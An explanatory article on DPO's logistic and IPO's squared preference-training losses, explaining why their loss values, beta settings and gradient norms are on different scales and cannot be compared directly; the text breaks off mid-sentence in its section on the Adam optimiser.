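# Comparing preference-training losses fairly: logistic and squared objectives on different scales

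## What are the logistic and squared preference losses?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers collect prompts with two answers each, ask people or another model which answer is better, and adjust the language model's weights so that it favours answers like the better ones. A prompt with one answer labelled preferred and the other rejected is called a preference pair. The older method of learning from these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. They need only a loss function, a formula that turns the model's probabilities on a pair into one number that training tries to reduce.

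The two best-known losses of this kind are the logistic loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) and the squared loss of identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO spread quickly after its release in May 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B as models trained with it or a variant. Both losses depend on a preference pair through a single quantity, which is easiest to explain with an example.

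### From one pair to the margin h

For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the preferred answer might be "It is Canberra" and the rejected one "It is Sydney". A language model generates text in small units called tokens, here one per word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms.

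Two models now score both answers. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and the trained model is the copy whose weights are changing. Suppose both models give "It" 0.5 and "is" 0.8, and differ only on the city.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 (log −2.120) | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 (log −1.427) | −0.693 |
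| Trained model | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 (log −1.427) | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 (log −2.120) | +0.693 |

The log-ratio margin, h, is the gap under the trained model minus the gap under the reference model:

$$h = \left[\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\right] - \left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained and reference models. In the example, h = 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386. Lambert writes the same subtraction in three lines of code and notes that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, since that model never changes.

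At the first step of training the two models are identical, so h is zero for every pair. A positive h means that training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, even if that answer has become less probable. For example, if training had cut the two probabilities to 0.06 and 0.03, h would still be 1.386.

### The logistic loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wanted to get the outcome of RLHF without a separate reward model or sampling answers during training. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

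Their other ingredient is the goal of RLHF itself: the highest expected score, minus a constant beta times the drift from the reference model. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes. Mathematicians know the exact solution of this problem. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that formula for the score gives

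$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt.}$$

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is beta times h. The Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label is therefore $\sigma(\beta h)$, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

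With beta at 0.1, the loss on the Canberra pair starts at 0.693, the logarithm of 2, and falls to 0.626 when h reaches 1.386. The implied probability that a person prefers the Canberra answer rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, h would have to be about 22, which would shift the odds by a factor of about 3.5 billion. That shift is absurdly large for answers that differ by one word, but two answers of 200 tokens each could reach it with an average shift of only 0.055 in log-probability per token.

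### The squared loss

The logistic loss has no minimum, because it falls towards zero as h grows but never reaches it. It therefore keeps pushing the model to widen the margin on pairs it already orders correctly, though less strongly as the margin grows. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) proposed IPO in response to this, five months after DPO. A revised version appeared at a conference the following year (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024).

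Azar and colleagues define a general training goal, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(p) minus a constant tau times the drift from the reference model. Here p is the probability that a person prefers the model's answer to an answer from some fixed source, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the solution is the same as for DPO. If Ψ leaves p as it is (the "identity" in IPO's name), the solution is different and stays finite.

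Suppose there are only two possible answers, people prefer the first with probability p, and the fixed source produces the two equally often. The DPO optimum is then beta × h = log(p/(1−p)), and the IPO optimum is h = (2p−1)/(2 tau). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to beta × h at the DPO optimum, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, but moves the IPO optimum by less than 2 per cent of its maximum. At p = 1 the DPO optimum is infinite, so the rejected answer's probability goes to zero however large beta is, and the drift penalty that beta was supposed to set no longer works.

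Small samples make many preferences look that certain, though perhaps few really are. If the true p is 0.8 and three people label the pair, all three favour the first answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with a single label the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this than DPO because its separate reward model underfits in practice, which keeps the scores finite even where infinite scores would fit the data best. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

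The IPO loss itself is a regression. Each pair enters the calculation twice, once in its labelled order with 1/tau as the target for h, and once reversed with a target of zero. No single h can meet both, and the best compromise lies halfway:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau})^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

Dropping the constant leaves the squared loss:

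$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The target margin is 1/(2 tau), which is 5 when tau is 0.1. The same change in the model that lowered the logistic loss from 0.693 to 0.626 lowers the squared loss on the Canberra pair from 25 to 13.06. The two losses are in different units, so their values cannot be ranked against each other.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that, because h is measured from the reference model, a squared loss of zero means the trained model's gap on a pair differs from the reference model's by a fixed amount, whatever the reference model's gap was. With tau at 1, the target margin is 0.5, and a trained model that hits it exactly on the Canberra pair has a gap of −0.193, so it still assigns Sydney the higher probability.

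### One family of curves

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that both losses belong to a family of the form f(beta × h), whose members differ only in the function f. The idea comes from classification. A pair scores 1 if the model fails to order the two answers as the label does (h at or below zero) and 0 otherwise. The average of this 0-1 error over a set of pairs is the share of pairs that the model gets wrong.

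Training cannot work on the 0-1 error directly. The error is a step function, flat on either side of zero, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same and gives no indication of how to reduce it. The standard remedy in statistics is to replace it with a surrogate, a convex curve (one that never bends down) with a negative slope at h = 0, so that training at least starts in the right direction. The logistic and squared losses are both surrogates of this kind, as is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

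| beta × h | 0-1 error | Logistic, log(1 + e^(−beta × h)) | Hinge, max(0, 1 − beta × h) | Squared, (beta × h − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.127 | 3 | 9 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.313 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 4 |

To the left of zero, all three losses rise as the misordering gets worse, with the squared loss rising fastest. The curves are even more alike around zero. Tang and colleagues expand f there and find that any smooth member of the family behaves like a squared loss as long as the trained model stays close to the reference model. The curves differ most to the right of zero, where the logistic curve keeps falling, the hinge is flat from 1 onwards, and the squared curve turns back up.

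That upturn is odd if the aim is only to order pairs correctly. A pair at 3, which the model orders correctly, has the same loss as a pair at −1, which it orders incorrectly. The squared loss is therefore plainly worse on this side as a stand-in for the 0-1 error. The truncated quadratic loss, which Tang and colleagues also try, removes the upturn by setting the right arm of the squared loss to zero. The case for keeping the arm is that it pulls back any pair whose margin has overshot the target, so IPO's squared loss keeps the trained model near the reference model as well as serving as a surrogate for correct ordering.

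Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (beta × h − 1)², as do Raheja and Pochhi (2026) in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, which puts the target margin at 1/beta. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (beta × h − 1/2)², with a target of 1/(2 beta). The first version matches the original when beta equals 2 tau, and the second when beta equals tau. The conference version of IPO from Azar and colleagues multiplies the loss by tau, which changes its values but not the target. Terminology is also inconsistent. Lambert gives the log-odds as IPO's Ψ, but that choice leads back to DPO. Raheja and Pochhi call the family f(beta × h) ΨPO, which is Azar and colleagues' name for their general objective.

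Four further objectives turn up in comparisons of DPO with IPO.

- SLiC, in the form that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, gave it for human feedback, combines the hinge loss with an ordinary supervised term.
- KTO, from *KTO* (2024), needs no pairs, only single answers marked good or bad.
- SimPO, from *SimPO* (2024), does without a reference model; as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets it out, it applies a logistic loss to the difference in average log-probability per token, less a fixed margin.
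- ORPO also has no reference model, and adds to the usual supervised loss on the preferred answer a term that compares the odds of the two answers.

### What happens in a training run

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a problem that is small enough to understand fully but has most of the parts of a full-sized training run. There are three possible answers, a, b and c, and no prompt. In the training pairs, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. The model consists of three adjustable weights, which a standard formula turns into three probabilities.

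At each step the program draws a small batch of pairs, here nine, and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient as a vector. The program then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. Azar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for their three weights; for language models Tang and colleagues used 0.00001 and 0.00003. Adam, the optimiser in the three-answer experiment, also divides each weight's move by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Runs on language models commonly add gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit until its norm equals that limit.

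Training runs differ by chance because the batches are drawn at random and, in larger models, any added weights start at random values. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Azar and colleagues trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every setting with 10 seeds. DPO ended with all the probability on answer a at every regularisation strength they tried. With IPO, stronger regularisation kept the model closer to the uniform reference model, and the results hardly varied from seed to seed.

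The theoretical difference does appear in training, at least with three answers and perfectly consistent labels. Azar and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their experiment also has no held-out data, which are pairs kept out of training to check whether the model has learned something beyond the pairs it saw, because three answers leave none to spare. Tang and colleagues reran the example with other choices of f and found the same difference between the logistic and squared losses. They think it matters less for real data, where preferences are almost never deterministic and the logistic loss is reasonably well behaved.

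## Why can their loss values not be compared?

At the first step of training, h is zero on every pair, so the loss depends only on the formula and its constant. With beta and tau both at 0.1, the logistic loss is 0.693 and the squared loss is 25. On a shared chart, the squared-loss curve would start about 36 times as high as the logistic curve, even with the same model and data.

These are also the numbers that standard software gives at its default settings. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, has a single parameter named beta, with a default of 0.1. According to the manual page *DPO Trainer*, this parameter stands for tau when the user switches to the IPO loss. TRL logs the result as "loss" in both cases. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) follows the same convention in a comparison of DPO, IPO and other methods, with one beta of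 0.1 and therefore a target margin of 5 for IPO. Li kept the model family, data and optimiser the same and varied only the loss function, which is good experimental practice but does not make the loss values comparable.

The two losses differ in meaning as well as size. A model that has learned nothing from the pairs has a logistic loss of 0.693 and a squared loss of 25. The logistic loss means that the model gives the observed labels a geometric mean probability of $e^{-0.693}$, or 50 per cent. The squared loss means that its margins typically lie 5 away from their target.

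### Two models, ranked in opposite orders

Suppose a test set has three pairs, and two trained models have the following margins on them. Beta and tau are still 0.1.

| | Margins h | Logistic loss | Squared loss | Pairs with h above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.644 | 16 | 100% |
| Model B | 15, 15, −2 | 0.400 | 83 | 67% |

Each of model A's pairs has a logistic loss of log(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.644 and a squared loss of (1 − 5)² = 16. For model B, each of the two pairs at 15 has a logistic loss of 0.201 and a squared loss of 100, and the pair at −2 has a logistic loss of 0.798 and a squared loss of 49. So B is better by the logistic loss and A is better by the squared loss.

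B's mistake barely raises the logistic loss. With beta at 0.1, a margin of −2 is scaled to −0.2, and the loss on that pair is only 0.105 above its starting value. The two wide margins reduce the total loss by more than that.

The squared loss does put A first, as accuracy does, but this is partly luck. Most of B's squared loss comes from the two pairs that it orders correctly. If B's third margin rose from −2 to 15, its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent and its squared loss would also rise, from 83 to 100. The average squared loss always splits into two parts:

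$$\text{average of } \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 = \left(\bar h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{variance of } h$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average margin. For model B the first part is 18.8 and the second is 64.2, so the loss is high mainly because the margins are uneven. Neither part depends directly on how many margins are above zero. A model with a margin of 10 on every pair orders them all correctly, but its squared loss is 25, the same as before training.

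In other examples, only the logistic loss agrees with accuracy. A model with margins of 12, 12 and 12 has a logistic loss of 0.263 and a squared loss of 49. A model with margins of 5, 5 and −1 has a logistic loss of 0.564 and a squared loss of 12, so the squared loss is lower for the model that gets a pair wrong.

### What does rescaling repair?

Dividing each loss by its value at the first step does not remove the disagreement between the two losses, because dividing by a positive constant cannot change which of two models has the lower loss. Both curves then start at 1 and fit on one chart, but model A still has the higher logistic loss (0.93, against 0.58 for model B) and the lower squared loss (0.64, against 3.32).

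Some of the gap between 0.693 and 25 is only a matter of notation. When tau is half of beta, Tang and colleagues' version of the squared loss is the original up to a constant factor:

$$\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{(\beta h - 1)^2}{\beta^2}$$

When beta is 0.1, the factor is 100, so an untrained model has a loss of 100 in one notation and 1 in the other. Both losses reach their minimum at h = 10. The factor also multiplies the gradient, but it doesn't change which model is optimal.

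Unlike dividing by 100, setting tau to beta/2 moves the target margin, from 5 to 10, which reverses the example's result. Model A's squared loss becomes (1 − 10)² = 81 and model B's becomes 64.7, so the squared loss now ranks B first, as the logistic loss does. The earlier disagreement therefore came as much from the habit of giving beta and tau the same value as from the shapes of the two curves.

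Tang and colleagues divide the logistic loss by log 2 so that both curves pass through 1 at h = 0 when plotted together. Even with this scaling, the curves have different shapes and separate quickly away from zero.

| beta × h | Logistic loss divided by log 2 | Squared loss, (beta × h − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 4 |

No constant factor converts one column into the other, and neither would a more elaborate formula, because the squared loss has the same value at 0 and at 2, while the logistic loss has different values at those points. Suppose one model has a margin of 10 on every pair and another has a margin of 25. They order the pairs equally well, but with beta at 0.1 and tau at 0.05, the first has the better squared loss (0 against 225) and the second has the better logistic loss (0.079 against 0.313).

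A more careful normalisation would measure how much of the possible improvement each run has achieved. This requires the lowest loss that any model could reach, which depends on how much people disagree. Suppose that nine in ten annotators prefer the first answer of a pair, and that the data include every annotator's label separately. A label in the opposite direction reverses the sign of h, so the average squared loss with tau at 0.1 is

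$$0.9\,(h-5)^2 + 0.1\,(-h-5)^2$$

The IPO loss is lowest at h = 4, where it is 9. The logistic loss used by DPO is lowest at h = 22, where the model's implied probability is 90 per cent and the loss is 0.325. A perfect IPO run would therefore end at 36 per cent of its starting loss, and a perfect DPO run at 47 per cent. Comparing these percentages would suggest that IPO had learned more from the data, although neither run could have done better. With real data, nobody knows the true split of opinion on each pair, so the lowest possible loss is also unknown.

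Scale has a more direct effect when developers add losses together. TRL allows this and gives each loss a weight of 1 by default. If the logistic and squared losses were added with equal weights and the shared constant set to 0.1, the squared loss would make up 97 per cent of the total at the start of training.

### Two DPO runs with different values of beta

Even two DPO runs cannot be compared by their losses if they use different values of beta. They look comparable on a chart because both start at 0.693, since the margin that beta multiplies is zero at the start. The next table gives the losses of models A and B again, with the same margins and only beta changed.

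| beta or tau | Logistic loss, A | Logistic loss, B | Squared loss, A | Squared loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.648 | 2,401 | 1,718 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.400 | 16 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.438 | 0 | 134 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.709 | 0.25 | 142 |

Changing only beta lowers model A's logistic loss from 0.688 to 0.313. It also changes the ranking, since model B has the lower loss when beta is 0.5 or less and model A has the lower loss when beta is 1.

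The reason is that beta determines which part of the curve the margins fall on. When beta is very small, every margin falls close to zero, where the logistic curve is almost a straight line:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2}$$

When beta is small, the logistic loss depends almost entirely on the average margin, which is 9.3 for model B and 1 for model A. When beta is large, B's pairs with a margin of 15 add almost no loss. Nearly all of B's total comes from its misordered pair, which has a scaled margin of −2 × beta, where the loss rises nearly in proportion to the size of the error. The squared loss can also be lower for either model, because tau sets the target margin. At tau = 0.01 the target is 50, and B has the lower loss because its wide margins are closer to the target than A's narrow ones. At tau = 0.5 the target is 1, which A hits exactly.

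In a real experiment, beta also affects the trained model, so a difference in final loss reflects changes in both the model and the scale. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes with DPO, using beta values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in the part of the search shared by all sizes. A model with a margin of 20 on every pair would have a loss of 0.598 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.371 at 0.04. Because the loss depends on beta, they also ranked learning rates separately within each beta value, but even then the loss on held-out pairs did not reliably predict benchmark scores.

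Researchers can recompute the loss of every run at a single beta if they have the margins of individual pairs. The logged average is not enough, because both losses depend on how the margins spread around it. TRL logs margins that include the factor beta, so researchers need to divide them by each run's beta first. Recomputing puts the runs on one scale, but the choice of beta can still decide which model comes first, as the last two rows of the table show.

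The same objection applies to scoring a DPO model and an IPO model with one common loss. The scores are then in the same units, but the squared loss favours the IPO model, which was trained to minimise it, and the logistic loss likewise favours the DPO model. A low score may therefore show only that the model was trained on that loss.

Variants of the logistic loss cause similar confusion. Two of those in TRL allow for wrong labels. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the given label with a small share, ε, of the loss for the reversed label. Robust DPO, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets it out, subtracts the reversed loss and divides the result by 1 − 2ε:

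$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

All three versions start at 0.693. With ε at 0.1 and beta × h at 3, the ordinary loss is 0.049, the conservative loss is 0.349 and the robust loss is −0.326. The conservative loss cannot go below 0.325 on any pair. The robust loss has no lower limit, so a negative value on a training chart is not a sign of an error in the code.

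### What can surrogate-loss theory guarantee?

Both losses are surrogates for the 0-1 error, and a low loss guarantees few mistakes, but the guarantee is loose. Divided by its starting value, each loss is at least 1 wherever h is zero or negative, and never below zero elsewhere. The average normalised loss is therefore an upper limit on the share of misordered pairs. In the original example, the normalised logistic loss limits this share to 93 per cent for model A and 58 per cent for model B. The true shares are 0 and 33 per cent, so the worse model has the tighter limit. The squared loss gives limits of 64 and 332 per cent, and the second is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

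Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), whose work Tang and colleagues draw on, developed a sharper guarantee for classification with noisy labels. It concerns excess loss, the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest expected loss any prediction rule could reach, and excess error, the same gap for the 0-1 error.

A model that orders this pair correctly conflicts with 10 per cent of the labels, which is the lowest error possible. A model that orders it incorrectly conflicts with 90 per cent, so its excess error is 0.8. Among all margins at or below zero, the average logistic loss is lowest at h = 0, where it is 0.693. Since the floor for this pair is 0.325, a model that gets the order wrong has an excess logistic loss of at least 0.368. Any model with a smaller excess must therefore have the order right. For the squared loss with tau at 0.1, the loss at h = 0 is 25 and the floor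 is 9, so the corresponding threshold is 16.

Repeating the calculation for every possible split of opinion gives a curve, which the theory calls ψ, and the guarantee over a whole population of pairs is

$$\psi(\text{excess error}) \le \text{excess loss}$$

Each surrogate has its own ψ. For the squared loss at tau = 0.1, ψ(θ) is 25θ². For the logistic loss, ψ(θ) is log 2 minus the entropy of a binary distribution with probabilities (1+θ)/2 and (1−θ)/2, and this difference is at least θ²/2. An excess squared loss of 1 therefore guarantees an error rate at most 20 percentage points above the minimum, as does an excess logistic loss of 0.02.

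The theory does not support treating 1 unit of squared loss as equivalent to 0.02 units of logistic loss. Each inequality uses a model's own excess loss to set an upper limit on its error, and the actual error may be anywhere below that limit. A DPO model with a limit of 10 points may therefore make more mistakes than an IPO model with a limit of 20. Calculating the limits also requires the excess loss, but a training log records only the total loss. To find the excess, researchers would have to subtract the floor, which they do not know and which differs between the losses.

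For a convex loss, the condition for such a guarantee is a negative slope at h = 0, which both losses have. Tang and colleagues connect this condition with Bayes consistency, the property that the best possible prediction has the same sign as 2p − 1, where p is the probability that people prefer the first answer. This is reassuring about how either loss would behave with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, but it is little help to a developer judging which of two finished runs is better.

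Consistency also concerns only the sign of the prediction. Even in the ideal case, predictions of different sizes minimise the two losses. Tang and colleagues note that if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward that minimises the logistic loss equals the hidden Bradley-Terry score, up to a constant. The reward that minimises the squared loss corresponds to the probability that an answer beats a typical answer from the source of the data. Two models with zero excess loss, each under its own objective, would therefore still differ.

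### When the same loss name covers two formulas

So far h has been the same quantity in both losses, but software may compute it differently. Some code divides the log-probability of each answer by its number of tokens, which gives an average per token instead of a sum. This puts the margin on a different scale, but the loss computed from it is still logged as "loss".

TRL went through such a change with IPO. Hugging Face had to correct the IPO results in its January 2024 comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO. *RLHF and alternatives*, a blog series from the data-labelling company Argilla, said that using IPO required the development version of TRL because of a discrepancy. The correction seems to have been a switch from sums to averages. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* manual for version 0.9.4, an older edition, states that the IPO loss uses averaged log-likelihoods "as per the paper", unlike DPO,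 which uses sums. Results from before and after the correction should not be pooled as if they came from one method.

Averaging the margin over tokens instead of summing it has a large effect on the squared loss. If two answers have 200 tokens each and a summed margin of 4, a tau of 0.1 sets the target at 5 and the loss is (4 − 5)² = 1, so the pair has almost reached its target. The averaged margin is only 4/200 = 0.02, which gives a loss of (0.02 − 5)² = 24.8, as if training had barely begun. To reach an averaged margin of 5, the model would have to shift the summed margin by about 1,000. Keeping the target equivalent to a summed margin of 5 would require raising tau from 0.1 to 20.

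If all answers were equally long, averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them would only introduce another constant factor, which a new value of tau would correct. When lengths differ, averaging can also change which answer scores higher. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a 100-token preferred answer by 3 and that of a 300-token rejected answer by 6. The summed margin is −3 + 6 = 3, so the pair counts as correct. Per token, the preferred answer has lost 0.03 and the rejected answer only 0.02, so the averaged margin is −0.01 and the pair counts as wrong. A program that sums and one that averages could therefore report different accuracies for the same model on the same pairs.

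The original IPO paper probably does not call for averaging, despite the manual's phrase. Azar and colleagues define h with the probability of the whole answer, which means summing log-likelihoods over tokens. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) treats averaging as a new element, and derives the averaged log-likelihood in the loss by adding an averaging operator to the mathematical problem behind direct preference training. Its motivation is that the earlier stages of training are insensitive to the length of texts, because they typically average the loss over tokens. In experiments, averaging led to a trade-off between the length of the generated answers and their scores, so it is more than a change of units.

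The current TRL manual, in a copy from August 2026, no longer includes the sentence about averaging in its description of IPO. It offers a length-normalised logistic loss as a separate option, "sigmoid_norm", which it credits to SimPO. The manual for version 0.9.4 describes beta as the reciprocal of the gap between the two answers' log-likelihood ratios, which would put the target at 10 when beta is 0.1, whereas the current manual equates beta with tau, which puts it at 5. A published IPO loss is therefore hard to interpret without the library version and the lines of code that compute h. The loss at the first step doesn't show whether the code uses sums or averages, because h is zero and the loss is 25 in both cases.

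## What do gradient norms show, and what does the optimiser do to them?

Training logs often show the gradient norm next to the loss. With beta and tau both at 0.1, the squared loss starts with a gradient norm exactly 200 times that of the logistic loss, on the same model and the same pairs. This factor comes from the formulas alone. The optimiser determines how much it affects the size of the weight updates.

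### The gradient of one pair

Both losses depend on the model's weights only through h. By the chain rule, the gradient is therefore the slope of the loss curve at h multiplied by the gradient of h. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities drop out of the second factor:

$$\nabla h = \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l) = v$$

The vector v has one entry for each weight in the model and gives the direction in which the margin widens fastest. On the Canberra pair, the contributions of the shared tokens "It" and "is" cancel, so v comes from the city alone. It is the same for both losses, which differ only in the number that multiplies it:

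$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\, v \qquad\qquad \nabla L_{\text{IPO}} = -2\left(\tfrac{1}{2\tau} - h\right) v$$

This number without its minus sign is the pair's coefficient. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive coefficient widens the margin and a negative one narrows it. The DPO coefficient is largest on pairs the model orders badly. Rafailov and colleagues think this weighting matters because, in their experiments, a version of the loss without the sigmoid factor could make the language model degenerate.

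At h = 0 the coefficient is beta/2 for the logistic loss and 1/tau for the squared loss. With both constants at 0.1 these are 0.05 and 10, a ratio of 200. If beta and tau are equal, the ratio is always 2/β². *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) contains the same ratio in a list of scaling factors, with 1/2 for DPO and 1/β² for IPO after taking out a shared factor of beta. (The rest of its IPO entry matches the original loss only if its log-odds term stands for h without the factor beta.)

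The ratio is much smaller when both losses have the form f(βh). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the coefficient for this family as −β f′(βh). With Tang and colleagues' version of the squared loss, this coefficient starts at 2β. With the version in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), it starts at β.

| Squared loss written as | Target margin | Coefficient at h = 0 | Ratio to the logistic loss |
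|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2 tau))² | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| (beta × h − 1)² | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |
| (beta × h − 1/2)² | 5 | 0.1 | 2 |

The first and last rows have the same target, but their gradient norms differ by a factor of 100, so norms depend on the notation as much as loss values do.

Measurements on a real model agree with the formula for DPO. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference data, using four values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.01 and five seeds per value. At the first logged step, the average absolute gradient per weight was proportional to beta to within about 2 per cent.

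The norm also depends on the length of v, which varies with the model and the data. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the DPO gradient norm for a prompt. The bound is proportional to beta, to the length of the answers and to the cube root of the preference variance, which measures how far preference probabilities for that prompt spread around one half. This is only an upper bound, but it gives a reason to expect different norms on different datasets even when the loss and beta are the same.

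### How the coefficients change as the margin grows

The next table uses the original form of the squared loss, again with both constants at 0.1. The percentages are relative to each coefficient's starting value.

| h | Logistic coefficient | Relative to start | Squared coefficient | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.062 | 124% | 20 | 200% |
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.045 | 90% | 6 | 60% |
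| 4 | 0.040 | 80% | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 76% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.035 | 71% | −2 | −20% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 54% | −10 | −100% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 24% | −30 | −300% |

As the margin grows, the logistic coefficient shrinks slowly and never changes sign. The squared coefficient reaches zero at the target margin and then turns negative, so the loss lowers the margin of a pair at h = 10 as strongly as it raises that of an untrained pair. In the same family, the exponential and Savage losses also keep raising the margin with a shrinking gradient, while the hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop raising it. Tang and colleagues regard losses that stop raising the margin, or start lowering it, as more strongly regularised at a given beta.

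A gradient norm has no sign, so under a squared loss with a target margin of 5, it is the same for a pair at margin 0 as for one at 10. The size of IPO's gradient falls until the margin h reaches the target 1/(2 tau), then rises. *AMaPO* (2025), which puts many preference losses into one framework, describes this magnitude as a monotonically increasing function, but that description fits the signed factor 2(h − 1/(2 tau)), not its magnitude.

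Under IPO, the norm of a batch-averaged gradient can be near zero because every pair has reached its target or because the pairs are spread evenly around it. For example, if a batch has two pairs with the same v and margins of 3 and 7, their squared-loss coefficients are 4 and −4, so the batch gradient is zero although neither pair is at its target. Two logistic-loss pairs with the same v can't cancel this way, because their coefficients are always positive.

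### Plain gradient descent

In plain gradient descent, each step is the gradient times the learning rate, so multiplying the loss function by two has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

If a single pair's v has length 10 and stays fixed during training, one step changes h by the learning rate times the coefficient times 100, the squared length of v. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step raises h by 0.005 under the logistic loss and by 1 under the squared loss. The logistic loss would need a rate of 0.2 to match the squared loss's first step.

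The squared loss also has an upper limit on its learning rate. At 0.005, the first step takes h to its target of 5. At 0.01, it takes h to 10, where the coefficient is −10, so the next step returns h to 0. It then keeps jumping between 0 and 10, and at any higher rate the jumps grow. The logistic loss at 0.01 adds only about 0.05 to h per step. An experimenter who used this rate for both losses might conclude that IPO is unstable and DPO is slow, when the two runs mainly differ in how far each step moves h.

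The same effect separates DPO runs with different values of beta. A smaller beta is supposed to let the model drift further from the reference model. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and found the most drift at an intermediate beta in the main sweep. The KL divergence per token was 0.83 at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, and the model barely moved when beta was very small.

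Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its coefficient falls below some tolerance. For a pair that training is moving in the right direction, the coefficient is largest at the start, where it equals beta/2. If beta is less than twice the tolerance, the coefficient starts below the tolerance and training effectively never starts. The tolerance appears to be about 0.0006, which puts the limit for beta at about 0.0012. This estimate comes from a fit to the same sweep that it is used to explain, so the agreement is not an independent test.

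Dividing the logistic loss by beta would remove the effect at the start of training, since the coefficient would then be 0.5 for any beta. Kruzhilov proposes a similar normalised loss with the same optimum as DPO.

### Adam

Most of this changes with Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. For every weight, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average s of their squares. It corrects both averages for having started at zero and then moves the weight by

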